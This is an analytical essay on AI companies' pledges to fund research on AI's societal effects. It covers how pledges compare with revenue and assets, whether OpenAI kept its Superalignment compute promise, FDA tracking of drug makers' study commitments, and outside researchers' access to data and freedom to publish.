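The companies' explanation that the work continues in other teams is reasonable in principle. A researcher who works beside the people building a product can influence it sooner than one in a separate institute, and OpenAI's Product Policy post seems to follow that logic. But she now has a manager with a launch date to meet. If the manager asks her to spend three months on the launch instead of a study of loneliness, no outsider will notice, whereas the closure of a named team makes the news.

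Outsiders could test the explanation by following the members of a closed team for a year or two. If most of them still study the same questions and publish at a similar rate, the company has probably told the truth. If half have left and the others now work on product features, the company has cut the research, however many "responsible AI" staff it has in total. The company could make the test much easier by naming who took over each project and how many full-time equivalents moved with it.

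OpenAI's economic research partly passes this test. Nearly two years after the reorganisation, it still had a named leader and was looking for staff. The same test would work for Anthropic's more recent merger. Societal Impacts had nine people before it joined the Institute, so a comparable figure for December 2026 would show whether the team has grown with the company or has lost people to the Institute's other work.

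## How large are the pledges when they are counted properly?

Anthropic's $200 million research fund equals about 26 hours of its recent revenue, or about a fifth of its operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Both comparisons are accurate, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The pledged amounts also need checking, because some announcements overlap and some "research" money pays for other things.

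### Totals that overlap

Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, $1 billion and $250 million to get $26.25 billion probably overstates the total, because each figure looks like part of the one before. The $250 million came two months into the year that the $1 billion was meant to cover. The overlap isn't certain, because the original purposes of the $25 billion don't obviously include jobs. If the whole $250 million falls within the year's plan, adding it to the $1 billion overstates the plan by 25%. Either way, only the $250 million should count towards research on AI's economic effects.

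Google.org's $15 million is also part of the total of more than $35 million that Johnson gives. That leaves a little over $20 million for the earlier years, and the whole fund has averaged roughly $12 million a year since 2023.

Anthropic mentioned the same $200 million in June, July and October, so adding up its announcements could give a total of $600 million. Its largest claim, made in October, is that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. Token Runner traced that figure to three sources: the new 5% fund, the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares, and a programme in which Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge. Anthropic did not say how much each of the last two contributes.

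The listing makes a rough split possible. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the founders' promise at $112 billion and the company at $1.5 trillion, both at the offer price. Twenty per cent of $1.5 trillion is $300 billion. Subtracting the founders' $112 billion and the fund's $70 billion leaves about $120 billion for employees' pledges and the match.

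Most of that $300 billion therefore depends on individuals. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. These people may turn out to be very generous, but they could reasonably choose to fund malaria nets instead of studies of chatbots, so their giving shouldn't count as Anthropic's research funding.

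### What to compare a pledge with

Pledges are usually compared with revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an early press figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company's amended filing replaced it with $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The research fund is 1.2% of either figure.

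But that percentage compares a pledge with no stated period to three months of sales. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $67.8 billion. The $200 million would be 0.3% of that if spent in one year, 0.06% a year if spent over five years, and 0.03% a year if spent over ten.

A fixed pledge's share of revenue also changes as revenue does. The fund equaled 1.7% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter, when the company announced it, but would have been 14% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Twelvefold growth in a year can make a serious pledge look trivial within months, and a collapse in sales can have the opposite effect.

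Accounting choices also affect the percentage slightly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon as revenue and records the partners' share as a cost. If a quarter of sales came through partners who kept 20%, leaving out their share would reduce revenue by 5% and raise the 1.2% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect could be larger in comparisons with a developer that sells mostly through partners and records only its own share.

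The table uses other figures from Anthropic's accounts. The operating expenses and available funds come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the contract payments come from Zinner.

| Compared with | Amount | $200m as a share | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.96bn | 1.2% | Size of the business |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $974m | 21% | What was left after costs |
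| Operating expenses, third quarter | $17.5bn | 1.1% | Place among all spending |
| Short-term computing, third quarter | $5.0bn | 4% | Size next to one urgent purchase |
| Contract payments due in the year from 30 September | $70.7bn | 0.3% | Size next to binding promises |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, 30 September | $146.6bn | 0.1% | Ability to pay |

Profit is a poor basis for comparison at a company growing this fast. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so a rule based on profit would have required it to contribute nothing. That loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the employee donation match, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The match cost ten times as much in that one quarter as the whole research fund, which suggests that the fund's size reflects a choice more than a limit on what Anthropic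 could afford.

Research spending would be a fairer comparison, because it sets money for understanding AI's effects against money for building AI. Research is only part of operating expenses, so the fund must be more than 1.1% of a quarter's research spending. If research made up half of those expenses, the fund would be 2.3% of research spending. But a developer's research budget may include a great deal of computing, and an hour of processor time doesn't cost the same as an hour of a survey interviewer's time.

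Spending on computing helps show what a company considers urgent. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent the equivalent of its entire research fund on short-term computing about every four days. It has also signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Computing brings in revenue and research on societal effects doesn't, so there is no reason to expect the two budgets to be close. The more telling difference is that contracts back the computing commitments but not the research fund.

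The OpenAI Foundation pays for its grants out of its assets, so assets are a better comparison than revenue. In October 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion. The $250 million is 0.2% of that, the $1 billion is 0.8%, and the $25 billion is 19%. These percentages would be half as large if the stake has since doubled in value.

### What the shares are worth

Over Anthropic's first two days on the stock market, the value of its Public Benefit Fund went from $70 billion at the offer price to $94 billion at the opening price, $82 billion at the first day's close and $75 billion at the second day's close. The $94 billion and $82 billion values are based on the share prices of $111.50 and $97.17 in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The $24 billion gap between the highest and lowest values is about 120 times the size of the research fund.

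The fund's formula magnifies the effect of a lasting rise in the share price. If the price passes the first threshold, $124.50, the board may add up to 2% of the company's shares. The Straits Times' first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so 2% is about 360 million.

| Situation | Share price | Shares in the fund | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | 847 million | $70bn |
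| Price rises 50%, board adds nothing | $124.50 | 847 million | $105bn |
| Price rises 50%, board adds the full 2% | $124.50 | 1,207 million | $150bn |
| Price then falls back to where it started | $83.00 | 1,207 million | $100bn |

A 50% rise could therefore more than double the fund's value. The last row also matters, because the formula has no provision for removing shares. If the board adds shares at the top of a boom, the fund keeps them after a crash unless the board decides otherwise.

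The formula's starting point was also a choice. Anthropic (2026) gives a May valuation of $965 billion. The company's value had risen by more than half from that figure when it listed at $1.5 trillion, though some of the increase was cash raised from investors. The listing also created about 1.4 billion new shares, so the fund's "5%" is now about 4.7% of the company.

None of these values shows how much the fund will spend. Selling the whole holding at an average discount of 15%, for example, would bring in about $60 billion instead of $70 billion. An annual amount is more informative. American tax law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. That rule doesn't apply to an LLC owned by a company, but at the same rate the fund would give away $3.5 billion a year. If research received 2% of that, it would get $70 million a year, slightly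 more than the $67 million a year that Anthropic's $200 million pledge would provide if spread over three years.

### What free credits are worth

Usage credits can be valued at their list price, at their cost to the giver, or at what the recipient would otherwise have paid. The first two measures already give different totals for OpenAI's August policy grants, a $2 million programme of which half is credits. If the recipients use half of their credits, and serving that use costs OpenAI 40% of the list price, the programme delivers $1.5 million at list price and costs OpenAI $1.2 million.

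Even the 40% varies with how much spare computing capacity the developer has. Running a researcher's job on processors that would otherwise sit idle overnight costs little more than the electricity, but a developer that is short of processors has to rent more or turn away a paying customer. Anthropic was in roughly that position in the third quarter, when it paid significantly more for short-term computing than for comparable capacity under long contracts. A credit used in a quarter like that could cost the developer more than its usual accounts suggest.

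List prices also change. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A price cut lets a researcher do more with $50,000 of credits, though the grant's stated value stays the same.

The credits may be worth less to the recipient than either of the other figures. If the psychologist could sort her transcripts with a rival's model for $20,000, $50,000 of credits saves her only $20,000. For a team that has to study this developer's model, credits could be worth their full list price. A developer can't be expected to work this out for each grant, but it can easily report cash and credits separately and count credits only when somebody uses them.

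### How much of a research fund pays for research

Some service programmes, such as Claude Corps, are easy to leave out of the count because they have their own budgets. Counting is harder when research, retraining and income support share one fund. A hypothetical set of 16 grants, all within Anthropic's usual range, shows how the money in such a fund might be divided.

| Type of project | Grants | Total | Payments and services for participants | Research staff, surveys and data |
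|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income pilots | 3 of $30m | $90m | $81m | $9m |
| Retraining and guaranteed jobs | 4 of $15m | $60m | $42m | $18m |
| Workplace experiments | 5 of $6m | $30m | $9m | $21m |
| Evaluations of existing policies | 4 of $5m | $20m | None | $20m |
| Total | 16 | $200m | $132m | $68m |

On these numbers, about a third of the fund pays people to do research. The other $132 million can also count as research spending, because an income pilot has to include the income, just as a drug trial has to include the drug. A fair test is whether the money would have gone out in the same form if nobody had planned to study the results, in which case it is aid.

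That test gets harder to apply as pilots grow. One of Anthropic's ideas is a "fire drill", in which selected programmes expand rapidly for job seekers across a state. Researchers would learn a lot from the first few thousand participants about whether the programmes can handle the extra demand, but the next 50,000 would mostly receive a service, though a valuable one if the programmes work.

The cheapest evidence often comes from evaluating programs that governments already fund, the bottom row of the table. If a state already pays for retraining, a $5 million grant can go entirely to comparing people who got a place with similar people who didn't. The same grant would cover only a sixth of one income pilot. Four such evaluations might produce more usable findings than funding a fifth expensive pilot, though they can't test a policy that no government has tried.

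It is even less clear how much of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million will go to research. Siddarth and Zaremba plan to help governments deliver programmes better and to support AI tools that help people with legal, financial and medical questions. These could do a lot of good, particularly in countries with few lawyers or doctors, but they count as services rather than research unless someone measures the results. The most useful disclosure for both funds would be two totals, one with the payments and services and one without.

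### Is there a right amount?

The best-known benchmark is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter operating expenses went on research, a third of that research spending would be about $2.9 billion for the quarter, more than 14 times the $200 million fund.

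That comparison would be unfair to Anthropic. The one-third target covers all work on making AI safe, including technical research on keeping models honest and under human control, and Anthropic does much of that work in-house. Societal-impact research is at most one part of the total, and the proposal gives no figure for its share. Technical safety research also needs expensive computing, so its costs tend to rise with the cost of building models, while the cost of interviewing a teenager does not. At $5 million a grant, $2.9 billion would pay for 580 projects every quarter, and there probably aren't enough experienced teams to run them well.

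Percentages of revenue have a similar weakness, because revenue can grow faster than the number of questions worth studying, as Anthropic's did when it grew twelvefold in a year. More use of AI creates more effects to study, especially in new countries and occupations, but a survey of 2,000 teenagers is about as accurate for ten million users as for one million.

It makes more sense to start with the research people need and work out what it would cost. An invented annual budget might include surveys of teenagers in ten countries at $1 million each, ten studies of junior jobs at $300,000 each, water and power monitoring at 20 data centres at $200,000 each, and three income pilots at $10 million each. The total is $47 million a year. If Anthropic spread its $200 million over five years, it would spend $40 million a year, $7 million less than the total. If all of that went to income pilots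 and other labour research, the teenage surveys and data centre monitoring would go unfunded, leaving a gap of at least $14 million a year.

One objection to measuring pledges against need is that somebody has to estimate the need. Developers have an incentive to estimate low and researchers to estimate high, while a percentage is easy to check and leaves less to argue about. Estimates may also miss harms that nobody has thought to budget for. An independent scientific body could address some of these problems by publishing a costed list of studies every year or two, with a reserve for unexpected needs.

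Revenue would still be useful for dividing the cost among developers. If the list cost $47 million a year and one developer had 40% of the industry's revenue, its share would be about $19 million. A small developer would pay little, and a fast-growing one would pay a larger share each year without anyone inventing studies to use up the money.

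## Have earlier promises of this kind been kept?

Some have, but the record is short and the most ambitious promise was reportedly not kept. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but six people familiar with the research team said the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI and its Foundation have since made two smaller promises and named recipients within months. Google and Anthropic also funded outside research before their current programmes, but neither company named the earlier recipients or their publications when it announced the newer money.

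### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

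The pledge was for alignment research rather than societal-impact research, and OpenAI described its work on economic disruption, addiction and overreliance as separate. It is still a useful test because OpenAI promised a stated amount of resources and outsiders later learned something about how much the researchers received.

The promised quantity was less exact than it looked. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the computing in the fourth year. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and that number doubled every year. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

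| Reading of the promise | First year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips in every year | 20,000 chip-years | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% of those chips in every year | 5,000 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1%, 1%, 2% and then 16% of those chips | 1,000 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |
| A fifth of all OpenAI's chips, including later purchases | 20,000 chip-years | 300,000 chip-years |

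The last reading doesn't fit the words "secured to date", but many people probably took it from headlines about "20% of its computing power". It would require 15 times as much computing power as the smallest reading. Even a full fifth of the original chips would have made up only 2.5% of the company's computing power by the fourth year.

Kahn's sources all said the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Its share came through the company's budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but the sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down this team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

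The public learned of the problem mainly because people left. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same day, Goldman (2024) relayed the news that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research efforts. Kahn's article followed four days later. The team had lasted less than a year, and OpenAI moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

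Kahn's sources were anonymous, which makes their account harder to check, but Leike's public complaint supports it. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. So the team may have suffered from a falling-out among executives, or OpenAI may never have budgeted for its promise.

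The sources also had a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that allowed it to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this power and was changing the paperwork, but an employee who could lose a large sum might still not have wanted to risk it by speaking. Although many people knew how much computing power the team received, the chance that any of them would tell the public (q in the promise-keeping condition) was lower than their number suggests.

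OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It gave its fullest answer after five US senators wrote to Altman in July 2024. In their letter, published on Senator Brian Schatz's website, the senators asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. The company replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. NDTV reported that Altman restated the commitment on X the next day.

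OpenAI's original announcement gives some support to its reading, since it called the new team the company's main bet but said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". However, the announcement introduced the team and the computing power in the same sentence, as parts of one effort. It also reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence, whereas the letter to the senators referred to AI safety in general. A project to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice would count under the letter but probably not under the announcement. OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism by publishing how much computing power it had used, but its answer on the 20% didn't include that figure.

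Closing the team made the promise harder to check, because it left no team whose share anyone could measure. The closure was not necessarily a mistake, though. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm so that they would no longer work apart from everyone else. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

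OpenAI seems to have broken the promise as its own researchers understood it. It is less clear whether it broke the literal promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. On the most lenient reading, a company that had delivered very little by December 2026 could still deliver most of the computing power in the final seven months.

### The People-First AI Fund

The OpenAI Foundation kept a simpler promise. In September 2025 it launched a $50 million fund for nonprofits and other mission-driven organisations. That December it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, an average of about $195,000 each. It awarded the remaining $9.5 million in 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

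Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the open call, so about one in 14 succeeded. The first 208 grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend them on whatever they needed, including rent and salaries. The Foundation hasn't published payment dates, so the public record covers only the awards. Still, a default on this many grants would be hard to hide, because any recipient could complain that the money hadn't arrived.

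Very little of the money appears to have gone to research on AI's effects. Of the six organisations named in the second round, five work in health. Dollar For helps low-income patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against about 18,500 diseases. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI tools. Every Cure and a genetics centre at Boston Children's Hospital, which also received a grant, do carry out research, but they study diseases. Some of the 208 community organisations may have used their unrestricted money to study AI's effects on local people, though the fund mainly exists to help such groups benefit from AI.

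The fund is good evidence that the Foundation gives away money when it has said it will, but much weaker evidence that it would keep paying for a study whose early results embarrassed OpenAI. A grant that helps a clinic adopt AI creates goodwill and perhaps new users, so the Foundation had little reason to back out. It also had little time to change its mind, since it awarded 81% of the money about three months after launching the fund.

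The Foundation has promised another $50 million for 2026 and planned to open applications on 15 June. It counts this toward the $1 billion it said it would spend over a year.

### OpenAI's policy grants

OpenAI offered the policy grants in April 2026, when it published a set of proposals called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* and invited outsiders to work on them. It named 14 recipients four months later. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports the same amounts as the company did, $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. Its details came from OpenAI, so it doesn't independently confirm that anybody has been paid.

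In its August announcement, OpenAI described its April commitment as one to support others in "testing, challenging, and building on" its ideas. The announcement didn't restate the sums OpenAI had offered, so readers can't tell from it whether the company awarded everything it had promised.

The projects match the stated purpose unevenly. Most of them build something, such as a framework for a "Right to AI" from the European Centre for International Political Economy. Some include real tests. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, for example, will simulate how households respond to government payments and compare the results with what households did under earlier policies. Challenges are harder to find, and none of the 14 summaries describes a project that sets out to refute an OpenAI proposal, although a study of tax options by the Tax Foundation could well criticise one. The list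 of winners doesn't show whether few critics applied or whether they applied and were rejected.

The words "up to" also make the promise of credits almost impossible to break. If the 14 projects used only $10,000 of credits between them, OpenAI would still have provided "up to $1 million". The cash is easier to check because it is a fixed total. OpenAI wrote in August that it "will provide" the money, so the announcement is evidence of an award but not yet of payment. The results are due in 2027, so nobody can judge the research yet.

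### Google's and Anthropic's earlier grants

Google.org's first Digital Futures grantees have had since 2023 to produce results. Johnson wrote in April 2026 that they had "already started to provide vital perspectives" and listed some of their subjects: how AI can help workers, from farmers to scientists, how it can help with cyber threats, and how to design rules that still allow innovation. All three descriptions emphasise AI's benefits or how to avoid holding it back, though the research itself may be more critical than Johnson's summary.

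Johnson doesn't name any of the 2023 recipients or their publications. There may be many publications, since think tanks mainly produce reports and usually thank their funders in them. An outsider could search for reports that acknowledge Google.org, but couldn't tell whether the search had found them all. Nobody can work out what proportion of the grants led to a publication without a full list of grants, because 12 reports would be an excellent result from 12 grants but a disappointing one from 40.

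Similarly, when Anthropic explained its switch from the small grants of 2025 to large ones in July 2026, it didn't list who had received the small grants or what the recipients had found. Those results would help outsiders judge the switch, which would look wise if most of the projects stalled but harder to justify if they produced several good papers cheaply.

Either company could settle these questions with a short table listing each grant's recipient, amount, payment dates and publications. The table should include failed projects, because a program with no failures probably chose projects that were too safe. A project that ended early because a school withdrew from the study wouldn't count against the company that funded it.

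### How American regulators track drug makers' promises

Drug makers also promise to study their products after release, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracks those promises. When the FDA approves a drug, it may still want to know whether the drug has a rare side effect or how it works in children. In some cases it can legally require the company to study the question, and it calls these studies "postmarketing requirements". In others, the company agrees in writing to a study that no law requires, which the FDA calls a "postmarketing commitment". Commitments are closer to an AI developer's research pledge, although a drug company is under more pressure to agree because it needs the FDA's approval.

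Each study is expected to have dates for submitting the final research plan, completing the study and delivering the final report. The company has to report the study's progress every year until the FDA closes the case. The agency then publishes totals in documents such as its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. The table explains the status categories and shows where the studies that the FDA and companies set up in fiscal year 2018 stood on 30 September 2024, at least six years later.

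| Status | Meaning | Required studies (316) | Agreed studies (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | The study hasn't started, and its planned start date hasn't passed | 4% | 0% |
| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of its original schedule | 10% | 2% |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule | 24% | 10% |
| Terminated | The company ended the study early and hasn't sent a final report | 0% | 0% |
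| Submitted | The company has sent a final report, and the FDA hasn't yet decided | 6% | 6% |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has accepted that the company did what it promised | 35% | 69% |
| Released | The FDA has excused the company, for example because the study is no longer feasible | 20% | 13% |

The difference between "pending" and "delayed" would be especially useful for AI research pledges that have paid out very little so far. A stated deadline would settle which label applies. Suppose a developer had promised that the psychologist's study would enrol its first teenagers by 1 March. If nobody had enrolled, the study would be pending in February and delayed in April.

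Companies fulfilled about twice as large a share of the studies they had agreed to do as of the studies they were required to do. In the latest figures for all open studies, from the end of September 2024, 489 of 1,636 required studies (30%) were behind schedule, compared with 79 of 386 agreed studies (20%).

Much of the gap between requirements and commitments comes from studies in children, which often have to wait for safety results in adults. Of the open requirements for studies in children, 41% were behind schedule, compared with 23% of all other requirements, which is close to the rate for commitments. Companies may also agree more readily to studies they expect to find easy. For these reasons, the gap does not show that legal force makes companies slower.

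The FDA generally judges delay against a study's original schedule, even if it has since accepted that the company needs more time, though it can formally extend the deadline for a study in children. But a study that misses one date loses the "delayed" label if it catches up in the next phase, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, so a trial that enrolled its patients a year late could appear to be on schedule by the time it reports.

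### What the tracking changed

The FDA's old records of promised studies made companies look much less active than they were and hid about half of the delays. In 2007 Congress ordered an annual review of the backlog, meaning every study still open when the new law took effect. The FDA's records classed 63% of the studies in its drug centre's backlog as pending and 7% as delayed. A contractor then checked those records against the underlying documents. A second FDA page, *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, gives the corrected figures as 14% pending and 15% delayed. Companies had already sent in final reports for another 36%, and a further 14% of the promises had been fulfilled.

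An AI developer's own tracker could contain similar errors even if nobody meant to deceive. A programme manager may forget to update a spreadsheet, or may list a grant as active after the researcher has moved to another university. Someone would need to check a published tracker occasionally against bank records and the grantees' own accounts.

The backlog has nearly disappeared since then. By the end of 2024 the FDA had closed 1,602 of its 1,636 cases, or 98%, according to its report *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. (The current list of open requirements also has 1,636 cases, but it is a different set of studies.) "Closed" doesn't always mean that a company kept its promise, because the FDA can also release companies from their promises. In the drug centre, which handled most of the backlog, companies fulfilled 72% of the promises and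 were released from 26%.

It is unclear how much of this progress came from tracking. Between the first and third annual reviews, final reports waiting for a decision in the drug centre fell from 565 to 197, while fulfilled promises rose from 209 to 701. A good part of the early improvement therefore came from FDA staff finishing their reviews of work that companies had already submitted. The same 2007 law gave the agency new power to require safety studies, and many of the old studies would presumably have ended within 17 years anyway. There is no comparable group of untracked studies to show what would have happened without tracking.

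Tracking hasn't stopped delays, as the 2018 studies show, and some companies still don't file their reports. Of the 750 annual status reports due in fiscal year 2024, the FDA received 583 on time and 66 late, and never received the other 101. These companies have a legal duty to report, and the FDA can take enforcement action over required studies. A voluntary tracker for AI pledges would probably have more gaps.

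The system also has flaws that developers could avoid. The FDA removes fulfilled and released studies from its public website after a year, which makes it hard for outsiders to compile a company's long-term record. The agency also warns that comparing its totals from year to year can mislead, because new studies join the list as old ones leave. Developers could list every grant permanently, grouped by award year. Readers in 2030 could then see what had become of every grant awarded in 2026.

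### The wording that exposed a shortfall

OpenAI's 20% pledge became a public embarrassment because it came with a number and a named team, which the White House commitments of the same month lacked. The team's members knew roughly what they had received and could compare it with the published figure.

A named recipient can also report whether the promised resources arrived. OpenAI described the pledge as covering safety work across the company, which left no single group that could say whether it had received its share. Outside grants have an advantage here because the recipients don't work for the company.

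The pledge had no unit of measurement and no dates. OpenAI could have promised the team at least two million chip-hours every quarter from October 2023, and promised to publish the amount used within 30 days of each quarter's end. A shortfall in the first quarter would then have been public by the end of January 2024, more than three months before the team closed. Leike and Sutskever would have had a stronger case inside the company, and OpenAI would have had a chance to explain the shortfall or make it up.

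A precisely worded promise is harder to adapt when plans change for good reasons. If the team had discovered that its best experiments needed more people and fewer chips, a fixed quota would have wasted computing power. The FDA deals with this by releasing companies from studies that no longer make sense. A developer could give an outside panel similar power to let it drop or change a promise, and the panel would publish its reasons each time.

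These three cases are far too few to show how often developers keep their word. If the People-First fund and the policy grants count as kept and the 20% pledge counts as broken, two of the three promises were kept, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 9% to 99%. Even that calculation assumes the cases are independent and randomly chosen, which they are not. All three come from OpenAI or its Foundation, and they are included because somebody announced awards or spoke to a journalist, so a broken promise that nobody reported would be missing.

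The cases also differ in too many ways to show why one promise went worse than the others. The 20% pledge was to run for four years and involved chips that OpenAI also needed for its products. The two sets of grants were small relative to the company's resources, and the awards followed within months. Competition for chips seems the most likely explanation, since managers kept refusing the team's requests for more of them, but the length of the pledge or the quarrel among executives may have mattered as much. The large pledges of 2026 aren't due yet. They will probably take years to pay out, as the 20% pledge would have, but most of the money, like the grants, should go to outside organisations that will notice if it doesn't arrive.

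## Can funded researchers get the data and publish unwelcome findings?

Developers let some outside researchers work with their data, but their published terms rarely guarantee that those researchers can report whatever they find. A company that pays a grant in full and on time can still shape the result by choosing the question and the researcher, controlling the data, and reviewing the paper before publication.

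Suppose the psychologist suspects that lonely teenagers become more dependent on chatbots that remember personal details. A developer that would rather not know could avoid or delay the finding without falsifying any data. It could fund research on parental controls instead, give the grant to a colleague who expects chatbots to help lonely people, or fund her but withhold the records of who had the memory feature switched on. If she finished the study anyway, it could ask for six months of revisions.

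### Who sets the question and picks the researcher

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can bias a field by funding honest researchers, a process it calls "industrial selection". In a hypothetical field of ten equally careful psychologists, five ask people to give up an app for a few weeks, a method that tends to find small effects, and the other five follow people for years. If a company funds only the first five, they might publish 25 papers while the others publish five. The short studies would then dominate the literature, and the psychologists who ran them would get the promotions and the next grants.

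A company can also fund good research on causes of a problem other than its own products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Coca-Cola, which paid for studies linking obesity to a lack of exercise, and argue that technology companies similarly prefer research on how users behave to research on how products are designed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties went undisclosed. Research with industry ties also tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features, which is some evidence for the argument about technology companies. But this is a correlation, and scientists who already preferred other topics may have been more willing to work with companies.

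OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange has a fairly open list of questions. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited proposals on ten subjects, including which occupations AI is displacing, who isn't benefiting from it, and whether it concentrates market power in a few firms. Several of these could produce findings OpenAI would dislike. But each project had to use data about OpenAI's tools, fit the priorities of its economic research team, and take no more than 12 months, which would rule out the economist's three-year study of junior office jobs.

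In August OpenAI named the first cohort, which has 14 projects by 19 researchers at universities including Chicago, Columbia, Yale and Seinan Gakuin in Japan. It had promised to favour applicants who had already published on their proposed subject or who had unusual data of their own. That is a sensible way to pick people who will finish within a year, but it gives established researchers an advantage. If a proposal matches OpenAI's current priorities, the company may also conduct a technical screening of whoever will do the analysis.

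Microsoft runs a similar programme, the AI Economy Institute. Its latest call for research centred on how "frontier firms" are reshaping work, according to Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*. Even an excellent study of the most enthusiastic adopters could reveal little about companies that tried AI and gave up on it.

### Who controls the data

Researchers in the Exchange get OpenAI-approved product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. They or their assistants must do the analysis themselves, because OpenAI's economists won't prepare custom data for each project. OpenAI also ruled out sharing conversations "under any circumstances".

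Privacy is a strong reason for that rule, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. But the rule forces researchers to trust OpenAI's classification of what people were doing. If OpenAI's software labels a tenth of job applications as ordinary office writing, the economist will overestimate how much chatbots help people at work, and she can't read the conversations to find the mistake. OpenAI could let an outside auditor check a small sample of the labels against the conversations, which would expose far fewer people than giving every researcher access.

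Anthropic publishes data instead of selecting who can see it. When it launched its Economic Futures programme, it promised to build and regularly publish datasets from its Economic Index that track AI use over time. The releases contain aggregate figures, such as the share of Claude conversations that involve each kind of occupational task. Anyone can use them without a contract, so Anthropic can't delay an unwelcome paper. The economist could use them in her study of junior office jobs.

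The releases leave out the conversations and any record that follows one person over time, so they would be almost useless to the psychologist, who needs to know whether the teenager who chatted every night in March was lonelier in June. Public totals also depend on what the company decided to count.

OpenAI's call for research on teenagers doesn't offer usage data. The psychologist could ask her 2,000 participants for their chat histories, but the teenagers with the most worrying conversations might be the least willing to share them. Anthropic's agenda for its $200 million fund doesn't mention usage data either. This omission matters less for an income pilot, which can rely on surveys and tax records, than for a trial of AI tools in the workplace.

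### Who can hold up a paper

OpenAI (2026) announced the Exchange as a way to produce "credible, independent evidence". In its call for proposals, OpenAI promises researchers independence in study design and analysis, but they have to share interim findings with its economists and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

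Privacy and legal compliance are fairly narrow grounds for requesting changes, but context is much broader. Suppose the economist finds that junior hiring fell by 12% at firms that use ChatGPT heavily. OpenAI might ask her to mention that output rose at the same firms, which would be fair. It might also ask her to wait until a companion study of new jobs is ready. The call sets no deadline for the review, includes no procedure for resolving disagreements, and doesn't specify whether OpenAI can refuse permission.

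The call isn't binding, so the answer depends on the agreement each researcher signs, which may well be more generous. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing a standard contract that gives it, for example, 30 days to identify confidential information, after which the researcher is free to publish.

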